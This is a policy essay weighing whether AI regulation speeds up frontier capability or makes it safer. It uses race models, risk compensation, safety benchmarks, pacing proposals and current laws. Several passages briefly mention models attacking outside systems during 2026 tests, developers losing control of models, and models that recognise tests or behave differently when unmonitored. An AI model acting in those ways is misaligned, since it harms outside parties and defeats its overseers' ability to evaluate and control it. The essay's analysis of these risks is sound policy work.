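Standards, sandboxes and shared tests mostly help a finished product reach its users. To claim that regulation also speeds up frontier capability and makes it safer, a supporter has to add several steps:

1. Clear rules increase deployment, because more customers trust AI products and more firms dare to sell them.
2. Deployment brings developers money and experience.
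3. Developers turn the money and experience into more capable models.
4. Safety improves at least as fast as the models become dangerous.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about safety. If rules increase deployment, revenue and capability but safety falls behind, they make a catastrophe more likely.

### From clear rules to stronger models

Clear rules help deployment most in fields such as medicine, where sellers need permission. Developers of general-purpose models rarely need permission, but clear rules might still help them sell to cautious customers, such as a bank that wants to know what its own regulator will accept.

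Deployment and revenue are strongly linked. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. But this growth came while most American AI rules were unsettled, so developers evidently did not need clear rules to find customers. A new rule for hospitals that raised a developer's revenue by 5% would be a large success, but it would add only as much revenue as about nine days of growth at the 2026 rate.

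Developers can also make progress by using AI in their own research, which does not depend on customers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used internal Anthropic data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking how much AI might speed up research.

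A new model can therefore start improving its successor before anyone outside the company has bought it. Rules about sales do little to speed up or slow down that process.

### Danger before the first sale

Unlike most faulty products, a frontier model can be dangerous before it is sold. Someone could steal it from the developer's computers, an employee could misuse it, or the developer could lose control of it during internal work. In the testing incidents of 2026, models attacked outside systems with no customer involved. Premarket approval and product liability come too late for such cases, and a sandbox covers them only if the developer enters the model before using it.

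If a chatbot gives nurses wrong doses, complaints come in and the company corrects the fault. Developers can't improve a safeguard against engineered pandemics this way, because even one failure could be catastrophic. The threat of lawsuits is also weaker for such harms, because the damage may exceed everything the company owns.

A model can also be less likely to contribute to a disaster but more dangerous overall, because the disaster could be larger. Suppose this year's best model has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 1,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is one. Next year's model is half as likely to contribute to a disaster, but the disaster could kill 10,000. The expected number of deaths rises to five, even though the developer can truthfully report that it has halved the risk of a disaster.

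Greater capability can also reduce danger. A model that finds flaws in software protects people if the software's owners can repair the flaws before attackers find them. Whether safety keeps up depends partly on who gets the model first and how quickly they act, and a release rule could influence this. But early access for defenders does not help if the developer has already lost control of the model.

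### When safety work lets developers go faster

Developers decide how quickly to release models partly by how safe they think the models are. Suppose they release a total of ten frontier models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about 9.6%. Then a breakthrough halves the risk from each model. If the developers respond by releasing 20 models a year, the chance barely changes, at 9.5%. If they release 30, it rises to 14%.

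Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the effect depends on how much people gain from taking more risk. An airline would gain very little from reckless flying, so safer planes lead to fewer crashes per flight. In motor racing, going slightly faster can win the race, so drivers use much of the extra safety to go faster. Frontier AI probably resembles motor racing as long as developers expect large rewards for being ahead.

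Rivalry can make the problem worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that race to deploy a technology whose failure would harm both. Each state can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. In one example, the state that is behind deploys its most powerful version only if the chance of disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. If the chance is above about 20%, the leader waits as well.

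Suppose researchers reduce that chance from 21% to 16%. Both states now use the most powerful version they have, and the total risk of disaster rises, even if they settle on the least dangerous strategies that neither would want to abandon. Further safety research lowers the total risk again, so a modest improvement can be worse than none even though a large one helps.

A regulator who counts safer models as a success should therefore also check how many more models developers release and how much more powerful those models are, though none of this is a reason to stop safety research.

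### What changes when a rule binds everyone

An older model shows why a developer may take risks it would rather avoid. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team gets 0. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to one another.

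Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows its own ability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *xse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail in those cases, so the expected loss is *x*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the teams choose that level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

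With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams. If two teams mind losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), they choose full safety and there is no disaster.

If one of the two teams in the first case raises its safety level to 0.9 on its own, it wins only 18% of the time. The chance of disaster falls only to about 43%, because the less careful team usually wins. If a rule holds both teams to 0.9, each still wins half the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Yet neither would stay at 0.9 without enforcement, since each could gain by cutting its own safety a little.

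This is a better argument for frontier regulation than the one about revenue and experience. A binding rule can leave every developer better off by its own standards without making any of them faster. The figures also show why coverage matters, since a law that binds American companies but not an equally able foreign rival is close to the case where only one team is careful.

Real people show some of the same behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A laboratory game cannot reproduce the pressures on a trillion-dollar company, but it suggests that a trailing developer may be the hardest to hold to a voluntary promise.

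Armstrong and colleagues also found a way that transparency laws could increase the danger. If the two teams in the first example know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. In other race models, openness can reduce the danger by revealing that the rivals are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile. As a compromise, developers could publish their precautions but send detailed capability results only to the government.

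Governments could also slow every developer at once by making computing power more expensive. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models this policy and finds that it is likely to improve safety if safety research needs a growing share of computing power as AI models become more capable. Otherwise, the case for higher prices is weaker.

No regulator enforces rules between countries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the state behind it agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. In the paper's model, both states sometimes have reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement. In practice, each would still need a way to check whether the other was keeping its promise.

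### Does safety research make models more capable?

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method to get AI to do what people want.

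It also made language models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that the models' greater reliability may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. A supporter of the optimistic argument could cite the same history, since a safety method clearly helped a product spread. It is much harder to say whether the method reduced catastrophic risk.

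Ren and colleagues examined the overlap between capability and safety more systematically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored dozens of models on general capability, using tests of subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and compared the scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many safety results rose closely with capability, so a developer could announce progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Other safety results did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

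Later findings are mixed. In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving reasoning models more computing time to answer made many kinds of attack on them less likely to succeed, with important exceptions. In this case, capability and safety improved together. But newer models have become harder to monitor and better at recognising tests. An average across all kinds of safety would hide the fact that some improved while others got worse.

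So it matters which safety research a government pays for. Companies already have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions. They have less reason to measure whether a model could help a terrorist, to protect it from foreign spies, or to check whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. This work adds little to what the model can do for customers. It could still speed up releases by reassuring developers, but it would not directly make the next model more powerful.

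### Proposals to slow the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

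On 30 November Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and it would allow the government to block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

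Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. OpenAI's leaders say developers should prove that their safety measures work before they build smarter systems, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting.

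David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable, since audits and resident evaluators would burden poorer rivals most. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests the companies may want to protect their market position. But the waiting period would set the leading developer back most, since it has the best model for doing research. Whether the plan is better described as regulatory capture would depend on details such as whether small developers are exempt and who chooses the evaluators.

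Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of Sacks's suspicion but not Sacks's opposition to the plan. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning it decide how fast everyone should go. This objection is an argument for regulators who are independent of the industry.

Others think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If nobody can see the edge, the driver has to stop, not just slow from 90 km/h to 50. Häggström supposes that once AI begins to improve itself, it might need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, or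 less if developers used the time to prepare the next model in other ways.

The disagreement is partly about whether tests will give warning before a model becomes dangerous. If they do, a slower developer has time to react, and a regulator with the power to block training can halt development. If they don't, the extra months help only if researchers use them to build safeguards that work without a warning. The tests are still poor, which is a strong argument for a pause. But a pause would be even harder to enforce than a slowdown, because a developer that ignored it would gain more.

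Opponents of any slowdown worry mainly about China. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". If a new law added 75 days to each generation of models, an American developer with a six-month lead would lose it within three generations, assuming nothing slowed its Chinese rival. The rival would probably slow down a little too, since it learns from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

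Abiri replies that a lead this small is not worth much. On one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safety for speed soon loses its lead but still faces the danger. This argument is persuasive for ordinary commercial leads, but less so if AI soon starts to improve itself, because a few months might then be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that possibility and still argues against a race, since AI that advances so fast would be the hardest to control and might provoke rivals to attack. It concludes that mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. That conclusion requires governments on both sides to understand the danger in much the same way, which they may not do.

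### What the laws try to do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. The law protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

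The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026) would add independent checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that plan, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough, with a report at least every six months.

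The verifiers would examine internal use as well as released models, which is an improvement on product rules. But the bill's safety standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $200 billion in benefits and carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the next model brings $500 billion in benefits, it could carry four times the risk and still pass. The bill therefore allows danger to grow along with capability, which the optimistic argument has to rule out.

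Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from June by the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model, restricting its sale or removing it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more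 details about the year's incidents and what they had changed afterwards. An open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. It is therefore uncertain how far the Commission's powers extend to a model that its developer uses only internally, and much of the new danger may come from such internal use.

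| | Main aim | Does release need permission? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Steer developers towards openness about risk | No | Yes, through reports to the state |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Steer, with outside checks on safety plans | Not under its audit and verification duties | Yes |
| EU powers | Steer, and stop a dangerous model if necessary | No, but the Commission can remove a model | Uncertain |
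| Amodei's plan | Slow the use of new models in AI research, and steer | The government could block dangerous training | Yes |

None of these measures mainly aims to speed up frontier capability. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, which could help university researchers and start-ups, but that is a small part of the law. A single federal law might save developers some legal costs, but the saving would be minor compared with what they spend on computing power.

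### Slower at the frontier, faster in use

A rule like Amodei's waiting period could slow frontier research without holding up customers, because it restricts what a developer may do with a new model in its own research. A hospital could still buy a product based on the model on the day of its release, if the product had passed any tests hospitals require. Meanwhile, regulators could use standards and advance approval of software updates to bring tested products to patients sooner.

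Most organisations are also far behind the frontier. A law firm that hasn't learned to use last year's model would lose little if next year's came three months late. For such users, training, reliable tests and clear responsibility for mistakes probably matter more than a slightly stronger model. Others would lose more, such as patients waiting for a medicine that researchers can find only with a better model. Supporters of pacing have to accept these losses and show that the reduction in catastrophic risk outweighs them.

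Faster deployment gives developers more revenue, which they can spend on training, so a government that only speeds up deployment will also speed up the development of more capable models. To prevent this, it would need a separate limit on training or on the use of AI in AI research. The limit would also have to cover customers. Otherwise a rival laboratory could buy access to a new model as soon as it is released and use it for the research that the model's developer must postpone.

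This kind of combination could work for some years, while existing models still have many useful things left to do. It would be harder to maintain if AI began to improve quickly without much computing power, because more developers could reach the frontier and a regulator might not know who they were.
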